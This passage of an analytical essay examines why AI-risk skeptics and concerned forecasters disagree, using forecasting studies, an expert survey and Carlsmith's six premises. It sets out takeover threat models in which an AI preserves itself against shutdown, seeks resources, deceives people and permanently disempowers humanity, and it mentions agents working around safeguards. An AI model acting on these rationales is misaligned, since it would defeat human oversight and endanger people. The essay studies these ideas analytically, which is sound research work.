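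The teams would also disagree about safety if strong AGI existed. Both say that nobody has solved how to align AI with human values, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect other methods of control to help, whereas the *AI 2027* team expects those methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

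## Beliefs about AI goals, human extinction and society's response

Even an AI capable of running the world would cause extinction only if something led it to harm people, it could kill all of them, and nobody stopped it in time. The two groups in the 2023 study disagreed about all of this. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely different routes to disaster were by 2100, with these median answers:

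| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% | 800 |
| AI causes extinction that neither humans nor AI intended | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
| Humans deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% | 18 |
| AI, or people using it, more than halves the population without causing extinction | 1% | 5% | 5 |

The researchers calculated the ratios before rounding the medians, which is why the first is 800 instead of 600.

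Of the three routes to extinction, skeptics thought people misusing AI was the most likely, while the concerned group thought it was the least likely. About three-quarters of the concerned group's total estimated probability of extinction came from an AI deliberately causing it.

The misuse figures help separate beliefs about AI's goals from the other beliefs. A person who wants to kill everyone needs a powerful enough weapon and weak enough defenses, but not an AI with dangerous goals of its own. The groups' estimates differ 18-fold for misuse and 800-fold for intentional killing by AI, so beliefs about AI's goals, and about whether people could control it, might account for a further factor of about 45.

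That is only a rough guide. The outcomes were mutually exclusive, so anyone who expected AI to kill everyone by the middle of the century had little probability left to assign to extinction caused by terrorists. The concerned group may therefore have thought misuse more dangerous than the 0.5% figure suggests. The boundary between intended and unintended extinction is also blurry. The researchers' examples of unintended extinction included AI systems that pursue profit and release so much carbon dioxide that Earth becomes mostly uninhabitable. Some participants may have thought that an AI that knowingly did this intended the result.

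### Whether AI would have dangerous goals

Most skeptics accepted that an AI could have dangerous goals but saw no strong reason to expect them. Gus pointed out that a sentient AI might be benevolent, indifferent or full of hatred, and might be happy to spend its time on pure mathematics. Gus gave a 15% chance that it would seek human extinction, and suspected that a few other skeptics would find this high.

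That number is surprisingly large for someone who put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.5%. If all the risk in Gus's estimate comes from an AI that seeks human extinction, then becoming certain that a superintelligent AI would seek it should raise the estimate only to about 3%. Most of Gus's optimism must come from other beliefs, including doubt that a superintelligent AI will exist by 2100.

The concerned group's main reply was instrumental convergence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. An AI can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off, and is unlikely to achieve it if someone gives it a different one, so it has a reason to prevent both. More resources and better reasoning would also help with almost any goal. People might then be a threat to the AI or be using things it needs. Xander, from the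 concerned group, thought the AI would have a use for all the atoms on Earth's surface.

If this is right, showing that few possible goals involve killing people is not enough, because killing people could be useful for many of the others. The skeptics' better answer was that violence and deception have drawbacks for an AI. Ash noted that predators choose their fights carefully because fighting takes energy and risks injury. Dean thought deception would use up an AI's resources and complicate its behavior, so a deceptive system would probably perform worse than an honest one, and people would catch it. Flint thought an AI in a hurry for resources would leave Earth, since nearly all of them are elsewhere.

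Kim suggested that a very powerful AI would have little need to exterminate humanity, while a weaker one would have more need but a good chance of failing. Xander replied that Earth's resources would matter most to an AI before it had expanded to other planets. Vincent, also from the concerned group, expected the first systems able to kill most people to still regard humanity as a threat. Kim's argument is persuasive only if AI never has both the motive and the means to exterminate humanity, or has both only briefly.

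#### Limited goals

Another dispute was about whether developers could avoid the problem by giving AI modest goals. In the essay that Eve posted on the forum, Andrei Plakhov argues that no engineer would give an unlimited goal to the AI in the standard example, which runs a paper clip factory and kills everyone to make more paper clips. Engineers use regularization, techniques that favor simple solutions and, in Plakhov's account, penalize extreme ones. The AI's reward would level off as output rose, and it would lose points for taking too long or spending too much. Making a billion paper clips in six months would score higher than making a quadrillion in a year. Plakhov accepts that such a system might steal, evade taxes or even get workers killed, but he argues that it would gain nothing by taking over the world.

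Stella, from the concerned group, replied that even limited goals can give an AI reasons to seek power. For example, an AI that must make a million paper clips by Friday will fail if somebody switches it off on Thursday. Wesley cited a technical paper and said its results covered many kinds of agents with limited goals. Wesley also doubted that cheating in a factory and taking control away from humanity required different kinds of reasoning, and thought a sufficiently powerful system could move from cheating to taking control without any infinite reward.

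Plakhov's argument weakens the simplest version of the paper clip story, but it shows only that careful engineers could remove one reason for an AI to seize everything. Stella expected that somebody would eventually build a very intelligent system with an unlimited goal. A safe system could prevent a disaster only by stopping the unsafe one, which would be difficult if its safety came from strict limits on what it could do.

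#### Human values and training

Some skeptics expected AI to learn human values from human data. One wrote that a vastly superintelligent AI would "of course" take power. This skeptic would in most cases be upset if it didn't, and expected developers to build each system on earlier ones, so that AI would "grow up" with human values. A person can therefore expect AI to take control and still think extinction very unlikely. Swoboda and colleagues quote a similar view from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

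The concerned group worried about goal misgeneralization, in which an AI behaves well in training but has learned a goal that leads it to behave badly in new situations. Stella compared an AI that imitates people to a person predicting what an animal will do. The person can often predict correctly without thinking as the animal does. Likewise, an AI might imitate people without sharing their motives, and its behavior in training would look the same whether or not it shared them.

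Eve replied that most of the examples in the research were of systems that performed badly, and that none showed a system becoming capable of interesting deception. Eve also argued that developers could inspect the answers their training process rated most highly and correct any mistakes. Inspection works best if bad goals produce visibly bad answers, and Stella doubted that they would. Neither side had a decisive experiment in 2023. Skeptics generally took this as a reason to keep their estimates low, while the concerned group gave more weight to the theory.

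#### Whether AI would remain a tool

Skeptics also thought AI might stay more like a tool than an agent, in which case its effects might resemble those of the internet. Eve wrote that language models were "not digital hyperhumanoid Machiavellis working to their own end". Vincent replied that companies have strong reasons to build systems that act more independently and to supervise them less, so AI that is only a tool today may not remain one. This makes it risky to rely on AI never having goals, though it doesn't show that an independent system's goals would be harmful.

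### Whether killing everyone would remain difficult

Skeptics often said that killing every last person would be extraordinarily hard. If this were the main reason for their low estimates, the two groups should nearly agree about disasters that leave many survivors, but their forecasts still differ enormously:

| | Skeptics | Concerned group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
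| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| Implied chance that mass death becomes an existential catastrophe | 12% | 63% | 5 |

The last row divides the second by the first. This calculation assumes that an existential catastrophe would also kill more than 60% of people within five years, which a slow collapse might not do. The medians it combines may also come from different people.

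The 167-fold disagreement about existential catastrophe is roughly a 32-fold disagreement about mass death multiplied by a fivefold disagreement about whether existential catastrophe would follow. If skeptics accepted the concerned group's 63% for the second question, their estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.12% to about 0.6%, still far below the concerned group's 20%. The difficulty of finishing off humanity therefore explains a factor of about five, or roughly a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale. It explains none of the gap in percentage points, which is wider for mass death than for existential catastrophe.

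In the 2022 tournament, it explained even less. Superforecasters' estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 18% of their estimate of AI-caused catastrophe, compared with 25% for the AI experts. That difference accounts for a factor of only 1.4 in an eightfold disagreement about extinction, although the tournament counted the death of just over 10% of humanity as a catastrophe.

Skeptics differed a lot on how much less likely extinction was than a smaller disaster. Dean gave a 2.1% chance of AI killing 60% of people and a 1.5% chance of it killing nearly everyone, so the difficulty of causing complete extinction hardly affected Dean's forecast. Hank thought the smaller disaster was four to five times as likely as extinction. Blake put the smaller disaster at 1.5% and extinction at about 0.1%.

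#### Weapons and remote survivors

Several skeptics doubted that nuclear weapons or engineered viruses could kill everyone, and thought that anyone who tried to do so would face enormous logistical problems. Claire mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people that outsiders can reach only by air or sea. Ike estimated that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea live in rural areas and grow or gather what they need. Blake said that people who used AI as a weapon would more often want to kill many people than everyone, including themselves.

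The concerned group thought these examples assumed too much about the future. Pascal expected an AI to spend years gaining public support and reshaping the world until few people lived out of reach. Riley thought a very advanced civilization could cause extinction with something like a small laboratory. Ume argued that people's inability to think of a method was little comfort, since a superintelligent AI could think of methods they couldn't.

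Vincent thought an AI might not need to be superhuman at much. If it could copy itself and was very good at breaking into computers, it could gain a lot of control, and might then trick people into sending it dangerous pathogens. This argument is more worrying than Ume's because it names specific abilities, but it still doesn't account for the survivors in Iqaluit.

Survivors also don't rule out an existential catastrophe under the study's definition. In a call with Blake, Wesley pointed out that an outcome with even millions of surviving hunter-gatherers would count if their economy never recovered. Blake replied that the economy would have to stay tiny for a million years. Skeptics who rely on remote populations surviving must therefore also expect the survivors to rebuild, and expect that whatever caused the disaster wouldn't prevent it.

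Pascal asked Flint and Claire whether they would change their minds if an AI could kill everyone with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint said yes. Claire compared this to how people mostly leave ants alone but might wipe them out if doing so took such a small share of their resources.

If the world economy grew 15% a year for 30 years, output would be about 66 times larger. Pascal thought 0.1% of an AI's resources probably wouldn't be enough to kill everyone in that world, unless the AI had invented some radical new technology. With 30% growth, output would be about 2,600 times larger, and Pascal thought 0.1% probably would be enough. If Pascal is right, how hard it is to kill everyone depends heavily on how powerful AI becomes.

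### Whether society would respond in time

Skeptics expected people to notice trouble and deal with it. James compared humanity to an immune system and expected it to use some AI systems to hunt for dangerous ones. Kim became more confident in regulation after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, because governments were paying attention. Ike pointed out that armies, intelligence agencies and companies all want to survive and would fight back.

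Similar arguments are common outside the study. Swoboda and colleagues name the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument" as one of the three most popular arguments in the media against worrying about AI as an existential risk.

James also described a "warning paradox". The more people worry about AI, the harder they will work to make it safe, so James's forecast was low partly because safety researchers' forecasts were high. This is reasonable as long as the researchers stay worried and can take effective precautions, but the forecast might stop being accurate if everyone adopted it and relaxed.

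The concerned group had less faith in institutions. Riley thought the world had handled nuclear weapons badly, with several near-disasters and continuing proliferation, and had done little better on climate change. Riley also thought regulation usually arrives years after the first problems. Zoe expected governments to find cooperation harder if they thought advanced AI would bring great economic and strategic advantages.

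Riley also worried about competition. A company might accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe for a much larger chance of becoming very rich, because it would keep the profits while everyone shared the danger. If five companies each took an independent 2% risk, the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe would be almost 10%. Vincent feared that models would also spread to less responsible developers, in which case even very good precautions at the leading companies might not be enough.

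The researchers didn't ask for the probability that society's response would be good enough, so it is hard to say how much this belief contributes to the gap. But skeptics don't seem to have been relying on particular laws. Five of the eleven said their estimates wouldn't change if the US adopted at least five of Luke Muehlhauser's twelve policy ideas, while all eleven members of the concerned group said this would make them less worried.

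In the call with Wesley, Blake said that current safeguards didn't seem sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't see how this led to Blake's one-in-a-thousand estimate. Blake expected future safeguards to be "haphazard and partially effective". But Blake also thought that humanity's decisions would matter more than the pace of technology, and that people were unlikely to be "collectively suicidal".

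This doesn't fully answer Riley, because a disaster caused by competition wouldn't require anyone to be suicidal. Each company could act sensibly by its own standards and still add to the danger.

The skeptics also hoped that early failures would be visible and small enough to learn from. Blake thought a limited incident might even reduce the risk if it alarmed people. Stella, listing the skeptics' best arguments, suggested that if progress were gradual, the most capable AI would face many others that were almost as capable and might have good reasons to stop it. Both arguments hold only if there is enough time between the first serious trouble and an AI that nobody can stop, and the concerned group expected that interval to be short.

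### Field's survey of AI experts

The skeptics in 2023 were mostly superforecasters, so their doubts about AI's goals might be specific to that group. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for similar divisions among 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship program that Field also attended.

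Field based the questions on transcripts of 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. Claude, a language model, extracted the main objections to worrying about AI, and Field turned the top nine into statements. Participants rated how familiar they were with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short passage and rated the statements again.

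These are the results for six of the statements before the reading:

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level or better AI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
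| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field concludes that experts hold two distinct worldviews. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off and that others exaggerate the risk. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

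These beliefs tend to go together, but the evidence that people form two separate groups is weaker. Field's diagram of the worldviews includes only the statements with the strongest correlations, which makes the division look sharper than it is. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstated those risks, at least 20% agreed with both. The two views are compatible, and the 2023 skeptics who took a 1% risk seriously held both.

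The survey gives only limited support to the idea that agency is the main dividing belief. Safety researchers differ least from academics on the table's two statements about AI's goals and drives, yet these are where they should differ most from other experts if the idea were right. The two groups are 0.36 points apart on self-preservation, compared with 1.64 on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Many academics seem to accept that AI could develop drives but are more confident that people could control it. The comparison is fragile, however, because the safety researchers' averages are all consistent with a group of just seven people.

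Familiarity with safety research was low. 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that others overstated catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15% thought they could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who weren't.

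Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. That may be true of some respondents, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers. Some participants read a short argument for concern by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and others read an ordinary news article about preventing misuse. Neither these nor the other two short passages had a statistically significant effect, but a few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether unfamiliarity causes skepticism.

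Field didn't ask for probabilities of extinction, so the survey can't show whether any of these beliefs leads to an estimate as low as 0.1%. Unfamiliarity is also unlikely to explain the low estimates of the 2023 skeptics, since two of them, Blake and Eve, listed instrumental convergence among the best arguments for concern.

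## Whether the low estimates rest on a few shared beliefs or many separate ones

If the skeptics' low estimates rest on one belief, their estimates should come close to the concerned group's when they assume it is false. Their estimates for different dangers should also rise and fall together, because a skeptic who holds the belief more firmly would give lower numbers to every danger it bears on. If the estimates rest on many separate beliefs, no single assumption should close most of the gap, and a skeptic who is unusually worried about AI's goals need not be unusually worried about engineered viruses.

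Tests of different assumptions so far suggest that the low estimates rest on many separate beliefs. Superforecasters remained much less worried than experts even when they assumed that general intelligence would arrive by 2070, and the difficulty of killing every last person explained only part of the gap in the 2023 study. But neither study asked anyone to assume that AI would become far more capable than all of humanity this century, which is the assumption most likely to undermine several of the skeptics' arguments at once.

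### The chain argument and its mirror image

Skeptics often explained their estimates by arguing that extinction would take a long series of events, many of them unlikely, and would be avoided if any one of them didn't happen. Gus, Flint, Hank, Claire and Blake all made this argument. In the survey that Rosenberg and colleagues ran at the end of the 2023 study, three skeptics named it as their main disagreement with the concerned group.

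In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote a version of the argument that predates the study. It holds that AI could threaten humanity's survival only after a long series of contingencies, and that the failure of any one of them "would negate the apocalypse". They reject it because AI already does harm and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated. That doesn't answer a skeptic who expects AI to do a great deal of harm and doubts only that it will kill everyone.

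The concerned group used the same kind of argument in reverse. Teshi, one of its members, called the skeptics' reasoning "default-success" because it holds that humanity survives unless everything on a list goes wrong. Teshi called the concerned group's reasoning "default-failure" because it holds that humanity dies out unless everything on a different list goes right.

The two lists can produce wildly different answers from the same numbers. Suppose there are five safeguards, and each has an independent 80% chance of working. If any one of them is enough to prevent extinction, then all five must fail, and the risk is

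0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.03%

If humanity needs all five, the risk is

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 67%

Two people could agree about every safeguard and still disagree about extinction by a factor of 2,000.

Most of the skeptics' safeguards would each be enough on their own to prevent extinction. For example, an AI won't exterminate people if it has no wish to harm them or if it can't reach remote populations. The concerned group listed things that all had to go well, such as solving alignment, careful behavior by companies and cooperation between governments.

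Neither list is quite right. One careless company doesn't doom humanity if other people can stop its AI. But an AI with harmless goals may do nothing to protect people from the next AI. A chain can also easily end up describing only one system, although the question covers every system built by 2100. If the 0.03% risk applied separately to each of a thousand systems, the total risk would be about 27%.

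Counting skeptics' arguments doesn't show how many beliefs the low estimates rest on, either. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort these arguments into categories, including claims that advanced AI is too far off, that people understand too little about it to worry, and that other problems deserve priority. The arguments come from many writers, so a survey of them will include many separate doubts even if each skeptic relies on only one.

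### Steps that share a cause

The chain argument gives a badly wrong answer if someone multiplies steps that have a common cause as though they were independent. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, each with a 30% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.24%

Now suppose that the steps all depend on a hidden condition, such as whether AI becomes far more capable than people. The condition has a 30% chance of being true. If it is true, each step is 90% likely, and if it is false, each step is about 4.3% likely. Each step still has a 30% chance overall:

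0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 4.3% ≈ 30%

But the chance of all five is now about 18%. Nearly all of it comes from the case in which the condition is true:

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 17.7%

A forecaster who considered the five steps separately, gave each a 30% chance, and multiplied the estimates would get a probability too low by a factor of more than 70.

Skeptics have a good reply, which is that a careful forecaster doesn't do this. The careful forecaster estimates the second step on the assumption that the first has happened, the third on the assumption that the first two have, and so on. Multiplying those numbers gives the right answer however closely the steps are connected. In the example, the numbers would look like this:

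| Step | Chance on its own | Chance if all earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 81% |
| 3 | 30% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 90% |
| 5 | 30% | 90% |

Once the first step has happened, the hidden condition is 90% likely instead of 30%, so the later steps should no longer be surprising. The numbers in the right-hand column multiply to 17.7%, as they should.

The reply shows that a chain can be sound, but people may still find it hard to use one well. They have to imagine that several things they consider unlikely have already happened, and set aside how unlikely those things seemed. Some critics call failing to do this the multiple-stage fallacy. They also suspect that people are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%, which lowers the total a little more with each step.

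A forecaster who gives a low probability to a late step in a chain therefore either sees real obstacles that would remain after everything earlier had gone wrong, or hasn't fully assumed that the earlier steps happened.

### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's six premises

The best direct test uses an argument by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out six premises that lead from the invention of advanced AI to an existential catastrophe by 2070, and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment, with funding from Open Philanthropy, had superforecasters assign their own probabilities to the premises in the same way. They first made forecasts alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform and made their final forecasts in May.

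The AI that Carlsmith has in mind would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion as examples. It would also be able to make plans and understand its own situation. These are Carlsmith's numbers and the superforecasters' medians:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Share of the logarithmic gap (own calculation) |
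|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such AI at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% | −6% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% | −4% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks worth using | 40% | 58% | −12% |
| Some of the AI seeks power and does more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 30% |
| This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 65% |
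| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 27% |
| All six, multiplied | 5.1% | 0.21% | 100% |

Neither Carlsmith nor Good Judgment published the shares in the last column. Carlsmith's product is 24.6 times the superforecasters', and on a logarithmic scale the premises' contributions to that ratio add up. For disempowerment, the calculation is

log(0.40 ÷ 0.05) ÷ log(24.6) ≈ 65%

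A negative share means that the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about that premise.

The skeptical forecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three of his six premises, which are that the technology will arrive, that people will have strong reasons to use it, and that it will be much harder to build safely than unsafely. If they had kept those probabilities and used Carlsmith's for the other three premises, their overall estimate would have been about 10%, twice his. So a belief that advanced AI is far off or that alignment is easy can't explain why their estimates were lower than Carlsmith's.

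The disagreement is concentrated in the fifth premise. If superforecasters accepted Carlsmith's 40% for it and kept their other answers, the product of their estimates would rise eightfold to about 1.7%, a third of his. Adopting his figure for any other single premise would less than triple it. This pattern seems to fit one central belief much better than the results of the 2023 study do.

But a premise can contain several beliefs. For AI to go from causing a trillion dollars of damage to permanently controlling the world, it would have to outmatch governments and other AI systems, pursue its aims after people had noticed, and keep control indefinitely. A superforecaster might say 5% because of one strong conviction that humanity would fight back and win. Another might have four separate doubts and give AI a little under a 50% chance of getting past each one, which also comes to about 5%.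 The chain shows at which step the superforecasters expect things to stop, but not their reasons for expecting it.

Three of the individual forecasts, made before the group discussion, show how much the reasons might vary:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such AI is feasible by 2070 | 90% | 90% | 35% |
| Strong incentives | 99% | 82% | 85% |
| Alignment is much harder | 50% | 10% | 20% |
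| More than $1 trillion of damage | 15% | 3% | 50% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 1% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Existential catastrophe | 75% | 20% | 99% |

All three were further below Carlsmith on disempowerment than on any other premise. This premise accounts for about 80% of the gap for A, but a little under half for B and C, who also had other important doubts. B doubted that alignment would be hard or that failures would be very damaging, and C doubted that the technology would arrive in time.

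The sixth premise, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics, isn't really a forecast. The superforecasters gave it 40%, meaning they thought that if AI permanently disempowered nearly everyone, this probably wouldn't be an existential catastrophe. Without that premise, the superforecasters' numbers imply a 0.5% chance of permanent disempowerment and Carlsmith's a 5.4% chance. The fifth premise then accounts for almost 90% of the gap.

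#### Whether the superforecasters conditioned properly

When superforecasters estimated the chance that all six premises were true, their median was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. Neglecting a common cause would produce a mismatch in this direction, but it could also arise because medians from different people needn't multiply to the median of their overall estimates. At least some individuals were fairly consistent. C's six numbers multiply to 0.29%, close to C's stated overall estimate of 0.3%, and A's multiply to 0.05%, against a stated 0.1%.

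Good Judgment also asked superforecasters directly for the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming general intelligence by 2070. They gave 6%. Dividing their 1% by the 80% they gave the first premise yields about a 1.25% chance by 2070 if the technology arrives. The extra 130 years must explain some of the difference. Asking about the catastrophe directly instead of in stages may also explain some, but the two questions define the technology differently, so comparing them doesn't show how much.

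Two people who took AI risk very seriously objected to Carlsmith's chain of steps itself. In *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith frames the problem as avoiding a catastrophe rather than reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thinks this may have biased Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers toward estimates that are too low. Nate Soares had a similar worry and thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, required many things to happen together. He used three steps instead of six, gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and put the risk above 77%.

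Soares's answer shows that the shares in the table depend on whose estimates are compared with the superforecasters'. Carlsmith was only moderately worried in his original report, although he later raised his overall estimate above 10%. He gave the third premise, that alignment would be hard, a lower probability than the superforecasters did, whereas someone nearly certain of it would give a higher one. Carlsmith also cautions that the exercise assigns subjective probabilities to imprecise claims. His chain of premises covers only AI that seeks power, so it leaves out misuse, which the 2023 skeptics considered the most likely route to extinction.

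### Different standards of evidence

The low estimates may have a common source in how skeptics weigh evidence, rather than in a belief about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that skeptics tended to rely on base rates (how often similar things have happened before) and real-world demonstrations, while the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

Blake told Wesley that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", and compared the scenarios of AI catastrophe to the fears that computers would fail in the year 2000. Gus had discussed enough thought experiments at college to be very wary of them. Wesley replied that comparisons with past events are less useful for AI than for most forecasts, and denied that the case for concern was convoluted. Wesley argued that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone,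 seem to be making progress, and don't know how to control its goals.

The concerned group also drew on history, pointing out that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived and concluding that less intelligent species often do badly when a more intelligent one appears. Skeptics thought it more relevant that humanity had survived for hundreds of thousands of years and that the world usually changes slowly. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether it was more extraordinary for AI to kill everyone or for humans to go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

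A rough calculation shows how much work a strict standard of evidence could do. If humanity is about 300,000 years old, one extinction in that time would be a rate of about 0.03% a century. Suppose a forecaster uses that as a starting point and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the theoretical case for a 20% risk is sound. The forecaster's estimate should be

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.03% ≈ 2%

That is about 17 times the skeptics' final median of 0.12%. To reach 0.12%, the forecaster would have to give the theory less than a 0.5% chance of being sound.

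Ordinary distrust of theory could therefore lower someone's estimate from 20% to 2%, a little under half of the distance to the skeptics' median on a logarithmic scale. To reach the median, a skeptic needs either extreme distrust or specific reasons to think that AI won't cause extinction. The skeptics had many specific reasons, so their estimates reflect more than distrust of theory.

A strict standard of evidence would still make their answers correlated. Someone who distrusts theory will give a lower probability to every step that only theory supports, even if the steps have no common cause. For the same reason, if the theorists were shown to be right about one step, this person should take the others more seriously. The large rise in the median skeptic's estimate after a positive METR finding is consistent with this, but skeptics could also react that way because the abilities themselves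 are dangerous.

#### What science admits as evidence

Some careful people deliberately exclude speculative arguments. In *Science and speculation*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) compares science to a court, which refuses to hear rumors about a defendant even when they are good evidence. Scientific norms are similarly conservative, which lets people with different starting beliefs agree on a set of facts, but slowly. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and by Cotra's account scientists took roughly another eighty years to reach a consensus.

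Cotra is very worried about AI but has some sympathy for these norms. She thinks basing policy less strictly on science would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to thoughtful AI regulation. But she worries that AI is changing too quickly for the usual process. In a 2025 trial by METR, AI tools from early that year seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, participants were so reluctant to work without AI that some dropped out or changed the tasks they worked on, which ruined the experiment.

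Excluding theoretical arguments about AI, as a court excludes rumor, doesn't by itself justify a very low estimate. A judge who excludes a rumor hasn't learned that the defendant is innocent, and excluding these arguments should likewise leave the size of the risk unknown rather than establish that it is 0.1%. A skeptic needs some positive reason for the low number, such as a base rate that still applies to a new kind of technology. Cotra shares much of the skeptics' caution about what should guide policy, yet her personal estimate is very different.

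Some arguments for concern are no longer speculative. Cotra notes that people used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and that there are now thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. A skeptic who asked for demonstrations should take these examples seriously. However, they support the early part of the case for concern much more directly than they support permanent disempowerment, where the superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith.

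That the two groups have different standards of evidence is easier to show than that those standards cause their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues take the groups' failure to converge as a sign that they differ on more than facts about AI. But they also say that the participants received little new evidence, so neither side had much reason to change its view.

The researchers did not test whether the same people would disagree about theoretical arguments in debates unrelated to AI, or whether people who trust such arguments forecast less accurately. They also wondered whether personality contributed to the disagreement. Skeptics met deadlines more often and communicated more by email, so they may be more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences, but the study didn't measure either trait.

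### Disagreements among podcast guests

People could also disagree about AI because they value different things. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first version December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for such differences in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. A group of language models extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones, then sorted the premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and value judgments.

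The models compared 9,182 pairs of conclusions about existential risk, each made up of one speaker's optimistic conclusion and another's pessimistic one. The two conclusions were incompatible in 82% of these pairs, compared with 37% of pairs about AI's effects on jobs and 26% of pairs about its effects on human relationships. Speakers disagreed about existential risk mainly over causes and forecasts. Values and definitions played a much larger role in the debate about relationships, where speakers disagreed about whether a bond with an artificial companion counts as real connection.

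The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can currently do. They disagree about how quickly it will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

Their arguments also have different structures. LeCun gives three separate arguments that people can manage catastrophic risks. One of them includes the claims that personal AI assistants will filter out manipulation much as spam filters block spam, that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, and that new discoveries in AI will spread too fast for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy combines his claims into a single argument. He argues that controlling a superintelligence forever would require something like software that stays flawless while it modifies itself, and that humanity would get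 no second chance after a mistake.

LeCun gives several separate reasons for optimism, but his claims about countermeasures and rapid spread both seem to depend on defenders having enough time to respond. Both would be much less reassuring if a single failure could be final, as Yampolskiy believes.

The results only weakly support the idea that the two sides rely on different kinds of evidence. Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 against 5.47, which is consistent with pessimists making longer theoretical arguments. But within each topic, both sides used a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. These categories may be too broad to show the difference that Rosenberg and colleagues noticed, because a causal claim is counted the same way whether it comes from an experiment or a thought experiment.

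Podcast guests are not a sample of careful forecasters, and they rarely had to give probabilities. The 9,182 pairs also reuse fewer than two hundred conclusions, so they are far from independent. The finding about values depends heavily on the models' inferences, because speakers left more than 40% of their value judgments unsaid. Still, it is consistent with the 2023 study, in which many skeptics considered their own low estimates worryingly high. The main exception is the superforecasters' answer to Carlsmith's sixth premise, which suggests that some of them disagreed with him about what would be lost if AI took over.

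### Several assumptions at once

The 2023 data can't show how many beliefs the low estimates depend on, because each entry FRI released covers only one crux, and nobody asked participants to assume several at once.

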